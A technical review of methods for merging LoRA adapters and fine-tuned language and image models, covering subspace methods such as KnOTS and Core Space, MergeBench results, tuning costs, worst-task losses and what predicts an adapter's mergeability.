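The first two terms, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, are the original updates at a quarter of their strength. B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ are cross terms, which neither training run produced. As Stoica and colleagues explain, A₂ compresses the input into a few numbers differently from A₁, and B₁ was not trained on A₂'s output. Merging eight adapters this way would give 8 original terms and 56 cross terms.

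The result also depends on the arbitrary signs of A₁ and B₁. Reversing every sign in both matrices leaves B₁A₁ and the adapter's behaviour unchanged, but it reverses the signs of the cross terms. Two adapters that behave identically could therefore produce different merges. Stoica and colleagues avoid this by computing each product BA first and merging only the products.

The sum of the products BA from T adapters of rank r can have a rank as high as T × r, so eight rank-16 adapters may need a rank of 128. The exact sum can be stored as one adapter by placing the B matrices side by side and stacking the A matrices, but that adapter is as large as the originals combined. Trimming or dropping individual entries of BA can raise the rank further. The higher rank matters only if the merged result has to remain a small adapter, because adding it to the base weights doesn't change the size of W.

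LoRA adapters also appear to have less in common with one another than full fine-tunes do. Stoica and colleagues fed the same images to models fine-tuned for eight classification tasks and used centred kernel alignment to compare the effects of fine-tuning inside their attention layers. This score is close to 1 when two models represent the same inputs in similar ways. It was very high for full fine-tunes and much lower for rank-16 LoRA adapters. They suggest this is because each adapter can work in only a few directions, and training on different datasets leads to different directions.

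Part of this difference may come from how the models were measured. Stoica and colleagues compared the outputs of the adapters alone for the LoRA models, but for the full fine-tunes they subtracted the base model's outputs from the tuned model's. That subtraction also captures changes passed on from earlier layers through the shared base weights, which could make the full fine-tunes look more alike.

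### How KnOTS finds shared directions

KnOTS (Stoica et al.) expresses all the updates in the same set of directions before merging them. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors a matrix into three others, UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular output directions, the diagonal entries of Σ are their strengths, and Vᵀ determines how much each input activates each direction.

For each adapted matrix, KnOTS works as follows:

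1. It computes the update ΔWᵢ = BᵢAᵢ for each adapter and places the updates side by side in one wide matrix.
2. It applies SVD to that matrix: [ΔW₁, ΔW₂, …, ΔWₙ] = UΣ[V₁ᵀ, V₂ᵀ, …, Vₙᵀ]. Every update now has the form ΔWᵢ = UΣVᵢᵀ, with the same U and Σ.
3. It merges the Vᵢᵀ matrices with an existing method, such as TIES. For trimming, it ranks the entries of ΣVᵢᵀ, because Vᵢᵀ alone doesn't show how strong each direction is.
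4. It multiplies the merged matrix by UΣ and adds the result to the base weights.

KnOTS has no effect on task arithmetic, because adding the Vᵢᵀ matrices and multiplying by UΣ gives the same result as adding the original updates. It helps only methods such as TIES, which treat each entry separately, so their results depend on the coordinates used.

Applying TIES without trimming to two updates, (3, 1) and (3, −2), shows this dependence. The first entries agree. The second entries have opposite signs and add up to −1, so TIES keeps only −2 and the result is (3, −2). If the coordinate axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the same updates become (4, 2) and (1, 5), up to a common factor. Their signs no longer conflict, so TIES averages both entries. In the original coordinates, the result is now (3, −0.5), which is the plain average of the two updates.

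Stacking the updates vertically in KnOTS gives the adapters shared input directions instead of shared output directions. In the image tests, this lowered average normalised performance from 68.0% to 65.4%.

### Later subspace methods

Several newer methods also merge adapters within a subspace, the limited set of directions that their updates use. *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space* (Panariello, Marczak and colleagues, 2025) does this without building the full-size updates. The method finds one set of directions that covers all the B matrices and another that covers all the A matrices. It then uses these directions to represent each adapter as a square matrix with T × r rows, where T is the number of adapters and r is their rank. Eight rank-16 adapters on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix are therefore merged as 128 × 128 matrices, and the change of coordinates loses no information.

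Core Space needs much less computation than KnOTS. *PGSB* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the main computation in preparing a merge grows with n³T² for KnOTS and n²Tr for Core Space, where n is the width of the weight matrix. In the example above, the figure for KnOTS is about 2,000 times larger. These estimates ignore constant factors, and Stoica and colleagues note that KnOTS could use a faster SVD designed for low-rank matrices.

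Liu and colleagues point out that the coordinate axes of a shared subspace can point in any direction within it. Their method, PGSB, uses the base weights W to choose the axes. It expresses W in terms of the adapters' shared input and output directions and emphasizes the directions that the adapters use most. It then rotates the axes so that each important output direction pairs mainly with one input direction. This is meant to stop TIES from splitting up changes that work together.

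Liu and colleagues applied TIES to the same eight image adapters in four sets of coordinates. Average normalised performance was 64.0% with the original entries, 64.5% with KnOTS, 68.3% with Core Space and 72.3% with PGSB. PGSB improved on the original entries by about 1 point or less with two merging rules that work on whole matrices. This fits the idea that coordinates matter most for methods that treat each entry separately.

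*CT-Merging* (Jo and Kang, 2026) focuses on differences in strength between adapters. It looks for output directions that many adapters share, counting each adapter equally regardless of the size of its update. In the remaining part of each adapter, it gives every direction the same strength but preserves the part's total size, so tasks with larger updates keep a larger scale. Finally, it adjusts the directions to reduce overlap between tasks. When Jo and Kang used one scale for all tasks instead of a separate scale for each, normalised performance on the worst of eight image tasks fell from 59.3% to 48.5% on the smaller of two models.

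### Merging into a single small adapter

Most of these methods produce a full-size update. Developers may want a rank-r adapter instead, for example to serve it alongside other adapters or train it further on limited hardware. To get one, they usually merge first and then use SVD to keep only the r strongest directions.

*Compress then Merge* (He, Ding et al., 2026) argues that this favours adapters with large updates. Suppose one rank-1 adapter has a strength of 10 and another, in an unrelated direction, has a strength of 1. The best rank-1 approximation of their sum keeps the first adapter and discards the second. Size is also a poor guide to usefulness, because LoRA training can create strong directions that contribute little to the task, including the intruder dimensions described earlier.

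He and colleagues reverse the order, first looking for r input directions and r output directions that can approximate all the adapters reasonably well. During this search, their method rescales the updates so that large ones don't dominate. A setting called β ranges from 0, which makes all the updates equal in size, to 1, which keeps their original sizes. The method then expresses each original update as an r × r matrix in these directions, merges the matrices with a rule such as TIES, and converts the result back into an adapter.

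The final rank can't exceed r, so the result needs no further compression. The method still loses any part of an adapter that lies outside the chosen directions. With many unrelated tasks, r directions may not be enough for all of them, whichever step comes first.

### What data each method needs

A few methods use task data to calculate the merge itself. Fisher merging estimates how much each weight matters to each task and uses those estimates as weights in the average:

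θ = (F₁θ₁ + … + Fₙθₙ)/(F₁ + … + Fₙ), separately for each weight

The developer estimates the importance values F by running example inputs from each task through that task's model and computing gradients, which takes a lot of memory. RegMean instead chooses the weights of each linear layer so that the merged layer's outputs are as close as possible to those of the separate models. It needs statistics about the inputs that each layer receives on each task. According to Yadav and colleagues, these statistics take up as much space as the model itself.

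The other methods calculate the merge from the weights alone, but most still need data for choosing their settings.

| Method | Settings to choose | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | none | none |
| Task arithmetic | λ | validation examples from every task, or the default λ = 0.4 |
| TIES | λ and k | validation examples from every task, or the defaults λ = 1 and k = 20% |
| DARE-TIES | λ, p and a random seed | validation examples from every task; the usual default for p is 0.9 |
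| Fisher merging | λ | example inputs from every task, and validation examples for λ |
| RegMean | few or none | input statistics from every task |
| KnOTS, Core Space, PGSB | those of the merging rule | none to find the shared directions; validation examples for the rule's settings |
| Compress then Merge | β and those of the merging rule | none to find the shared directions; validation examples for the settings |
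| CT-Merging | overall scale, number of shared directions | none to find the shared directions; validation examples for the scale |

Merging methods can perform poorly with default settings. In Yadav and colleagues' tests on T5-base, an older language model, TIES scored 73.9 with tuned settings and 69.7 with the defaults, while task arithmetic scored 73.2 with either. When they removed the parts of TIES one at a time, fixing the scaling factor λ at 1 hurt performance more than omitting any of the three steps.

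Papers often call a method "data-free" when only the merging calculation needs no data. Stoica and colleagues describe KnOTS this way, but they tuned its settings, λ and k, on held-out examples. They tried ten values of λ and then ten values of k, which means testing about 20 merged models. For a library of 50 tasks, tuning one merge this way would take 1,000 validation runs, one for each model on each task, and trying every combination of the two settings would take 5,000. They used the same λ for every task because tuning a separate one for each would take a lot of computation.

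This requirement weakens one of the main arguments for merging, that it can combine adapters whose training data are confidential. Each task's owner could run the validation tests privately and share only the scores, but adapters downloaded from strangers may come with no test data. The choice of score also matters. Jo and Kang chose the overall scale that gave the best average across tasks, but performance on one task can drop sharply even when the average is good.

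## How much task performance does merging lose?

Merging five fine-tuned language models into one loses between 10% and 17% of their task performance on average, depending on the method. The loss is close to zero with some base models and above 40% with others. Merged LoRA adapters lose between 4% and 14% on closely related language tasks, and between 24% and 38% on a varied set of image tasks. A merged model can also score well on average and still be hardly able to do one of the tasks.

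### Five specialists in one model

*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these tests. Its eight base models are the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion). A pretrained model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned one has also been trained to follow requests. The researchers trained five specialists from each base model, for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. All 40 specialists were full fine-tunes, not LoRA adapters. Their training sets ranged from about 6,000 examples for the multilingual models to more than 590,000 for mathematics.

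The team then merged each group of five with eight methods and scored the results on 12 test sets. Six are averaging, task arithmetic, Fisher merging, RegMean, TIES and DARE. The seventh, Consensus task arithmetic, keeps only the weight changes that matter to at least two tasks. The eighth, Localize-and-Stitch, trains a mask to select the most important weights for each task and merges only those. A second version of it needs no training data and keeps the largest changes instead, so there are nine results for each base model. The table gives normalised performance in percent, averaged over the five domains.

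| Base model | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | Localize-and-Stitch | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, pretrained | 66.4 | 70.3 | 61.7 | 76.8 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 89.9 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 90.4 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, pretrained | 57.0 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 74.6 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 94.4 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, pretrained | 89.4 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 90.2 |
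| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 98.3 | 104.6 | 101.1 | 100.1 | 99.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 81.1 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 91.7 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 95.1 | 90.9 |
| All eight | 83.1 | 87.2 | 84.8 | 89.7 | 86.0 |

The base model affected performance more than the merging method did. Averaged over the nine results, normalised performance ranged from 69% on the weakest base model to 99% on the strongest, while the methods' overall scores ranged only from 83.0% (Fisher merging) to 89.7% (Localize-and-Stitch). The ranking of methods also changed between base models. TIES was the worst of the nine on the pretrained 2B Gemma and the best on the instruction-tuned 3B Llama, while RegMean was the best on the pretrained 3B Llama and the worst on the instruction-tuned 9B Gemma. An organisation therefore can't rely on the overall ranking to choose a method for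 its own model.

He, Zeng and colleagues conclude that merging works better on stronger base models, meaning larger or instruction-tuned ones. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* had already reported a similar pattern for Google's PaLM 2 models with up to 64 billion parameters. Instruction tuning raised the mean for all four pairs of models, but the evidence for size is weaker. Larger pretrained models retained more on average, but all nine results were lower for the instruction-tuned 8B Llama than for the 3B one. The team also write that merging consistently recovers over 90% on the 8B and 9B pretrained models, but only 6 of the 18 results in their table are above 90%.

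The comparison between sizes is also confounded, because the larger models were trained at five times the learning rate and their mathematics specialists had a round of reinforcement learning that the smaller ones did not.

### What a score of 90% means

Normalised performance is the merged model's score divided by the specialist's, so it depends on the base model's score as well as on how much of the specialist's improvement survives merging. Suppose a specialist scores 80 and merging loses half of what fine-tuning added. If the base model scored 70, the merged model scores 75, and its normalised performance is 94%. If the base model scored 20, the merged model scores 50, and its normalised performance is 63%.

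This probably accounts for part of the advantage of instruction-tuned models in the table. Such a model can already follow instructions and solve some mathematics problems before anyone trains a specialist from it, so a merge could get a respectable score even if it destroyed every specialist's improvement. Another explanation, from He, Zeng and colleagues, is that specialists trained from an instruction-tuned base have more training in common and end up closer together. Both explanations could be true. An organisation that wants to know whether its fine-tuning survived the merge should also score the untouched base model and measure how much of the gap between the base and the specialist the merged model closes.

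Merged models can also score above 100%. On the instruction-tuned 9B Gemma, five of the nine merged models did better on average than the specialists, and Consensus task arithmetic reached 106.5%. A specialist isn't necessarily the best possible model for its task, and training on the other domains may add something useful.

### Tuning, time and forgetting

Choosing a merging method's settings can take longer than the merge. The next table gives the number of merged models that He, Zeng and colleagues had to test for each method. The last column shows the share of the base model's score that merged models kept on six general tests covering broad knowledge, reading comprehension, medical questions and translation.

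| Method | Merged models to test | Normalised performance | General ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0 | 83.1 | 91.0 |
| Fisher merging | 0 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| RegMean | 5 | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 10 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| TIES | 30 | 84.8 | 91.7 |
| DARE | 30 | 83.1 | 87.1 |
| Consensus task arithmetic | 35 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, no data | 5 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 0 | 89.7 | 87.8 |

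On the 3B Llama models, averaging was the fastest method, and TIES and DARE were the slowest because each has two settings to search together. TIES scored 1.7 points higher overall than plain averaging, while DARE showed no improvement over it. Localize-and-Stitch and Fisher merging avoid the search, but their peak memory use is about as high as that of full fine-tuning, and an organisation may have chosen merging to avoid needing that much memory.

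He, Zeng and colleagues recommend starting with averaging. They suggest then trying task arithmetic or the data-free version of Localize-and-Stitch if validation data is available, and RegMean or the full version of Localize-and-Stitch if the original training data is available. Several of them also developed Localize-and-Stitch, so its first-place ranking would be more convincing if an independent team confirmed it.

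The tuned methods may have been at a slight disadvantage in this test. Most of the test sets have no separate validation examples, so the team tuned on substitutes, such as general science questions for mathematics and a word-prediction test for multilingual understanding. Settings that suit a substitute may not suit the real task. An organisation with held-out examples from each of its own tasks might get better results from the same methods.

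Strengthening the task vectors raises task scores but also increases forgetting. On the pretrained 3B Llama, task arithmetic reached 72.9% normalised performance and kept 88.4% of the base model's general ability, while averaging reached 57.0% and kept 97.3%. TIES kept the most general ability overall, which fits the idea that merging only the largest changes leaves more of the base model intact. DARE, which drops changes at random, kept less general ability than TIES.

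Forgetting was worst in the larger pretrained models. The merged 9B Gemma models kept between 60% and 82% of their base's general ability and the 8B Llama models between 69% and 81%, while none of the merged 2B and 3B models fell below 84%. The higher learning rate may be one cause, because it moves the weights further from the base. The larger pretrained models also kept more of the specialists' skills, so a test suite limited to the merged tasks would have missed their loss of general ability.

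### Merging against multi-task training

He, Zeng and colleagues also found that multi-task training generally did better than merging on the five domains, particularly when the tasks don't conflict and the developer can put together a balanced mixture of training data.

Outside the five domains, the merged models retained more of the base model's knowledge than the multi-task models did. A developer can also keep a merged model closer to the base by lowering λ, without retraining. He, Zeng and colleagues think the case for merging is strongest when data is hard to mix, for instance when some languages or safety topics have far fewer examples than others.

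If one team has clean examples of every task in similar amounts, these results support pooling the examples. If separate customers won't share their data, having a single model means accepting a 10% to 17% loss in task performance.

### Merging public checkpoints to improve the base

Hitit and colleagues tested whether merging other people's fine-tuned models improves the base model's general performance. They downloaded 12 public checkpoints (saved sets of fine-tuned weights) for each of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. The checkpoints, which nobody had designed to work together, include a theorem prover, finance models, several models for particular languages and one that evaluates offers from the television programme *Shark Tank*. The team merged random groups of 2 to 10 checkpoints, with 15 groups of each size, and then all 12, and scored every merged model on 16 standard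 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

On average, a quarter of the individual checkpoints beat their base model, and the typical checkpoint was 1.1 percentage points worse. Merging with task arithmetic reversed this. The table shows the mean change from the base model across the four models, in percentage points, and in brackets the share of merged models that beat the base.

| Method | 2 checkpoints | 4 | 8 | 12 |
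|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 (49%) | +0.50 (88%) | +0.87 (100%) | +1.02 (100%) |
| TIES | +0.11 (78%) | +0.14 (85%) | +0.17 (85%) | +0.13 (75%) |
| Model Stock | +0.02 (53%) | +0.06 (77%) | +0.10 (82%) | +0.13 (100%) |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 (22%) | −1.75 (22%) | −2.00 (17%) | −2.36 (0%) |
| Iso-C | −0.47 (33%) | −1.23 (30%) | −2.70 (10%) | −5.36 (0%) |

Model Stock moves the base model's weights towards the average of the checkpoints, and moves them less when the task vectors point in different directions. TSV-Merge keeps only the strongest directions of each update and removes the overlap between tasks. Iso-C adds up the updates and then gives every direction in the sum the same strength. The team also tried Subspace Boosting, which strengthens the weaker directions of a finished merge. Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting performed about the same as task arithmetic alone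 when merging 12 checkpoints (+1.07), but much worse when merging two (−4.52).

Only task arithmetic reliably and noticeably improved on the base model, but for three of the four models the gain was below one point even with all 12 checkpoints. It also beat the best single checkpoint for three of the four models, though the two Qwen models' best checkpoints were easy to beat because they scored below the base. The 8B Llama had one unusually good checkpoint, which scored 59.0% against 56.9% for the base, and no merge matched it.

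The settings explain much of the gap between task arithmetic and TIES. The software divided the summed task vectors by the number of checkpoints, so task arithmetic with λ = 1 was in effect simple averaging. The checkpoints' task vectors were nearly perpendicular and partly cancelled, which left a small update, and any λ from 0.1 to 1.9 gave about the same accuracy. Without the division, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose.

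Hitit and colleagues ran TIES with λ = 0.1, which keeps its merged models close to the base. They chose this value, the lowest they tried, because accuracy dropped steadily as λ increased to 1.9. They suspect that trimming and sign election remove the small and opposing changes that would otherwise cancel, and that the large changes left over have no skill in common. The experiment is good evidence that TIES doesn't turn a random collection of checkpoints into a better general model, but it provides little evidence of how well TIES preserves skills that an organisation trained on purpose.

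MergeBench measures whether the merged model can still do each specialist's job, while Hitit and colleagues measure general knowledge and reasoning, which most of the checkpoints weren't trained to improve. A merged model could completely lose the ability to judge *Shark Tank* offers without any effect on its scores on these 16 benchmarks. It could also keep every specialist's skill and still score below the base model. Owners of task adapters can conclude from this study that averaging many unrelated models seldom harms general ability, but that aggressive merging methods often do.

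A smaller experiment in the study is closer to what an organisation might do. For both Qwen models, the team merged three medical checkpoints, three mathematics checkpoints, and then all six together. With the standard methods, the merge of six did about as well in each field as the merge of three from that field alone. Checkpoints from distinct, well-defined subjects thus seem to interfere with each other less than a random selection does. But the baselines are themselves merges, so the comparison leaves out any performance the individual checkpoints lost when they were merged in threes.

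### LoRA adapters on language and image tasks

Both of those studies merge whole models. *Compress then Merge*, by He, Ding and colleagues, reports results for each task when merging LoRA adapters. It uses two sets of rank-16 adapters that the KnOTS team had published, which modify the attention matrices. One set adapts a language model, Llama 3 8B, to six language inference datasets, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The other set adapts an image model, CLIP, to eight classification tasks, including classifying cars, textures, satellite photographs, traffic signs and handwritten digits.

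Each merge produced either a full-size update or a single rank-16 adapter. The paper's own method always produces a single adapter, so it has no full-size result. The figures are average normalised performance in percent.

| Merging rule and coordinates | Language, full-size | Language, one adapter | Images, full-size | Images, one adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIES, original entries | 90.7 | 90.7 | 63.9 | 63.4 |
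| TIES, KnOTS | 92.9 | 92.7 | 64.4 | 63.4 |
| TIES, Core Space | 93.4 | 93.1 | 67.7 | 65.3 |
| TIES, Compress then Merge | none | 94.2 | none | 69.8 |
| DARE-TIES, Compress then Merge | none | 95.6 | none | 70.7 |
| Iso-C, original entries | 91.4 | 88.3 | 75.9 | 65.7 |
| Iso-C, Compress then Merge | none | 88.8 | none | 66.3 |

In the best results, merging lost 4% on the language tasks and 24% on the image tasks. Much of the difference is probably due to how similar the tasks are. The six language datasets are variations on one task, so an adapter trained on one should help with the others. The image tasks, such as recognizing traffic signs and classifying satellite photographs, have much less in common. On RTE, a language dataset with two possible answers, several merged adapters did slightly better than the adapter trained for it.

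In the language test, each specialist also kept its own unmerged classification head, the small final layer that turns the model's internal values into a label, and the team attached the right head before testing on each dataset. A merged model in ordinary use would have to produce all its answers through the same output layer, without being told which dataset a question came from. The 4% loss is therefore more a lower limit than an estimate of the loss from merging a library of assistants that write free text.

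Compressing the merged update into one small adapter lowered scores by at most 0.3 points with TIES on the language tasks. With Iso-C on the image tasks, it lowered them by about 10 points, because the full-size update used many more directions than one rank-16 adapter can hold. The team's method kept improving as the merged adapter's rank rose to 64, four times the rank of any original adapter. A developer who plans to fuse the merged update into the base weights anyway has no reason to accept this loss.

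Iso-C was the best full-size method on the eight image tasks but the worst of the five methods in the table of public checkpoints. Researchers develop and compare many merging methods on those image tasks, but a method's rank there is weak evidence of how well it merges language models, and even weaker evidence of how well it merges a mixed collection of them.

### The worst task behind a good average

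The scores so far are averages over tasks, which can hide a large loss on one task. In the language test, Iso-C in KnOTS coordinates produced a single adapter that retained, on average, 86.3% of the accuracy of the adapters trained for each task. It retained between 87% and 100% on five of the six datasets, but only 56.5% on the sixth, QNLI. The adapter trained for QNLI was right 94.5% of the time, so the merged one was right about 53% of the time, only slightly better than guessing between QNLI's two possible answers.

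Other methods were also weak on QNLI. Merging with TIES in the original coordinates retained 90.7% of performance on average but only 74.0% on QNLI. The best method, DARE-TIES after compression, retained 94.2% on QNLI and at least 92% on every dataset. Its average was only about 5 points higher than that of ordinary TIES, but it would spare QNLI users a large loss in performance.

On images, even the best single adapter performed very unevenly across tasks. It retained 96.5% of the specialist's accuracy on scene recognition but 38.3% on traffic signs, where accuracy fell from 92.7% to about 35%. The three tasks that lost the most accuracy (traffic signs, house numbers and satellite photographs) all had specialists above 90% accuracy. Perhaps they lost the most because fine-tuning had improved accuracy on them the most.

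Jo and Kang's *CT-Merging*, also tested on image models, is partly meant to fix this problem. But on the smaller model, the worst of eight tasks lost two fifths of its performance even with a separate scale for each task.

MergeBench averages each score over five domains, so the same caution applies. A score of 90% could mean a 10% loss in every domain, or no loss in four domains and a 50% loss in the fifth. An organisation can guard against the second case by setting a minimum score for each task before it starts tuning, then rejecting any merge that misses one.

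### Adding more adapters

In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated how much factual memory is lost with each further adapter in a merge. They collected 15 recent research papers, wrote 450 questions about them and trained a separate LoRA adapter to store the contents of each paper, for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They then merged between one and five adapters with TIES and asked questions only about the papers in the merge, so every adapter was relevant and none was missing.

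Answers were best with a single adapter and got steadily worse with each one added. The decline appeared in a language model judge's ratings and in two measures of word overlap with the correct answers. These aren't accuracy scores, so they don't translate directly into the percentages above. The right knowledge was always in the merge, so only merging can explain the drop.

Facts may be harder to merge than skills. The answer to a question about one paper may depend on small details in one adapter, whereas five adapters that all teach a model to write code or follow instructions may partly reinforce one another. Back and colleagues suggest that DARE did poorly in a related test because dropping weight changes at random risks losing part of a memorised fact.

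In that related test, which merged three adapters, joining them so that their updates added up at full strength made the model's answers collapse. Dividing the sum by the number of adapters removed most of the loss and worked about as well as averaging, though TIES was still slightly better. If a merged model fails badly, it makes sense to try a smaller λ before blaming the adapters.

On two sets of long documents, NarrativeQA and QuALITY, the same study compared an adapter trained on a whole document with a merge of adapters that were each trained on one chunk of it. For each question, a search system picked three chunk adapters, and the team merged them with TIES. NarrativeQA scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and QuALITY scores measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

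| Base model | NarrativeQA, one adapter | NarrativeQA, three merged | QuALITY, one adapter | QuALITY, three merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.81 | 16.85 | 29.86 | 26.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.05 | 22.42 | 42.42 | 42.42 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.78 | 16.27 | 33.15 | 39.93 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.78 | 21.15 | 44.10 | 46.26 |

The adapter trained on the whole document always beat merging on NarrativeQA, where an answer may need information from all over a story. On QuALITY, merging matched or beat that adapter for three of the four models. The search system sometimes picked the wrong chunks, so the gaps on NarrativeQA reflect search mistakes as well as interference between adapters. The results still resemble those in MergeBench, where training on pooled data was generally better than merging, but not in every setting.

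The steady decline is compatible with the experiment with public checkpoints, in which merging 12 was better than merging 2, because that experiment measured general ability instead of special skills. Averaging 12 checkpoints gives each one a twelfth of its strength, so the harmful side effects of any single checkpoint fade and general ability recovers. Each checkpoint's special skill fades too, but the general benchmarks don't test for it. Even the general gains shrank as the merges grew. Going from two checkpoints to four added half a point, while going from eight to twelve added 0.15 points.

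An organisation with a library of 50 adapters has little evidence about how much performance it would lose by merging them. MergeBench merges at most five specialists, and the test of stored documents at most five adapters. The one experiment here with 12 language models did not measure whether their individual skills survived. The organisation could start by merging two or three adapters and compare the merged model with each task's own adapter before adding another, which would show where the losses become too large for its library.

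## Why do some adapters survive merging better than others?

An adapter is more likely to survive merging if the base model could already nearly do its task. Long training makes each adapter slightly better at its own task but can make the merged model much worse. Researchers disagree about how much it matters which adapters are merged together. No published method reliably predicts which merges will fail, so operators still have to test each merge.

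### A score for each adapter

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, gave each adapter a mergeability score. They merged the adapter with M others chosen at random, tested the result on the adapter's own task, and repeated this N times with new partners. The score is the average of the N results:

S = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)/N

Here fᵢ is the merged model's result on that task in the i-th merge. Most of the merges used KnOTS.

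Their first experiment used adapters that each corrected a single fact. The team took questions about people, places and other named things from the PopQA dataset and made them multiple-choice, with eight options each. Llama 3.2 3B answered 1,107 of the 1,931 questions correctly without training. For each of the other 824, the team trained a separate adapter on the Wikipedia page about the question's subject. They then merged each of the 639 adapters that fixed their question with 50 partners. An adapter's score was the share of its merges in which the model still answered that question correctly.

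The scores did not match the distribution expected if every adapter had the same chance of surviving, so some adapters do merge better than others. The best predictor of an adapter's score was how close the base model had been to the right answer. If the base model gave a wrong option a probability of 40% and the right one 35%, for example, the adapter had to close a gap of 5 percentage points. Adapters with smaller gaps to close scored higher. The size of an adapter's update (a correlation of 0.10) and the length of its training text predicted almost nothing.

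The second experiment used 81 adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct from Lots-of-LoRAs, a public collection. Each adapter solved its own task with at least 99% accuracy, and each merge combined it with 10 others. Here an adapter's score was the merged model's accuracy on that adapter's task. Scores were again higher for tasks on which the base model was already more accurate.

Adapters in the worst group, with scores below 0.2, did have larger updates, averaging 1.15 in size compared with 0.57 to 0.73 in the other groups. An unusually large update may therefore be a warning sign, but a normal-sized one doesn't guarantee that an adapter will merge well.

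The link with base knowledge also appeared with TIES, other LoRA ranks and full fine-tuning. It disappeared when the team took a simple average of the single-fact LoRA adapters. The team suggests too few of those adapters had intermediate scores to show a trend.

### Fragile adapters or a weak base?

The 81-task experiment uses the merged model's accuracy as its score, so it can't distinguish tasks where the adapter survived merging from tasks the base model could already do without it. Like normalised performance, this score is higher when the base model was already good at the task, even if merging keeps the same share of every adapter's improvement. Some correlation between the score and the base model's accuracy is therefore built into the measure.

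The single-fact experiment avoids most of this problem, because the base model had answered every question wrongly. Its results are still compatible with merging weakening all adapters equally, since a weakened update can change the model's answer when two answers are almost equally likely, but not when the model strongly favors a wrong one.

Under either explanation, the tasks that most needed an adapter can lose the most accuracy in a merge. Two of the image tasks from the previous section fit this pattern. In *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary LoRA adapter raised CLIP's accuracy from 62.6% to 76.8% on scenes, and from 47.5% to 92.1% on satellite photographs. In the merge by He, Ding and colleagues, scene recognition kept almost all of its specialist's accuracy, while satellite photographs were among the three worst tasks. But scenes would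 also have done better if both adapters had been erased, because CLIP without an adapter reaches 82% of the specialist's accuracy on scenes and only 52% on satellite photographs.

A fairer test would compare the share of each adapter's improvement that survives. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, define this as retention:

retention = (merged score − base score)/(adapter's score − base score)

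Rahamim and colleagues did not report retention for the 81 tasks.

They did use their finding to design a weighted merge. Each adapter's weight depends on the base model's error rate on its task, sᵢ = 1 − accuracy:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ)/[exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_T/τ)]

The temperature τ controls how much the weights differ. If two tasks have 10% base accuracy and two have 90%, τ = 0.5 gives each weak task a weight of 0.42 and each strong task 0.08, compared with 0.25 each under equal weighting.

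Rahamim and colleagues tried this on two weak and two strong tasks. The weak tasks kept more of their fine-tuned performance than with plain averaging, and the strong ones lost little or nothing. The paper shows the gain only in a bar chart, and four tasks are too few to show how large it usually is. But the method is easy to try, since it needs only the base model's accuracy on each task.

### Partners

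Rahamim and colleagues argue that mergeability depends mainly on the adapter itself. They took single-fact adapters with a perfect score and merged them with partners from groups with low, medium and high scores. The perfect-scoring adapters' accuracy hardly changed.

This test favoured the adapters least likely to depend on their partners, because it used adapters with perfect scores, which had survived every random set of partners. Adapters with middling scores might depend on their partners more. The number of partners also matters. When the team merged only about five adapters, the mergeability scores no longer ranked them correctly. The effects of individual partners may average out in a merge of 51 unrelated facts, but most organisations would start with far fewer adapters.

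Other work does find signs that the combination matters. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026), which also used tasks from Lots-of-LoRAs, found that merges worked better when the models' hidden states, the internal values they compute for an input, were similar. In one group of eight tasks, a single task collapsed under both task arithmetic and TIES while most of the others lost much less, so switching between these two methods would not have prevented the collapse.

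### Longer training, worse merges

Developers normally train an adapter until its score on its own task stops improving. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) found that this is often too long for merging. They trained specialists on eight image tasks and seven language tasks for between 2 and 2,048 steps, then merged those trained for the same number of steps, tuning the settings of each merge separately.

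The table gives average accuracy in percent for rank-8 LoRA adapters on the image tasks. With "early stopping", the learning rate dropped whenever validation accuracy stalled, and training ended separately for each task.

| Training | Separate specialists | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 steps | 87.6 | 60.3 | 61.1 | 50.7 |
| 128 steps | about 1 point lower | 65.4 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
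| Early stopping | 87.9 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 67.1 |

Training the specialists for 2,048 steps instead of 128 raised their scores by about 1 point but lowered the TIES merge's score by 16 points. The TIES merge of LoRA adapters for T5-Base, a small language model, also got worse with longer training. It peaked at 68.6% after 128 steps and had fallen 9.9 points by step 2,048, while the specialists kept improving.

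Fully fine-tuned models also merged worse after long training, though the losses were mostly smaller and plain averaging was largely unaffected. The effect persisted in T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. The experiments did not include current large language models.

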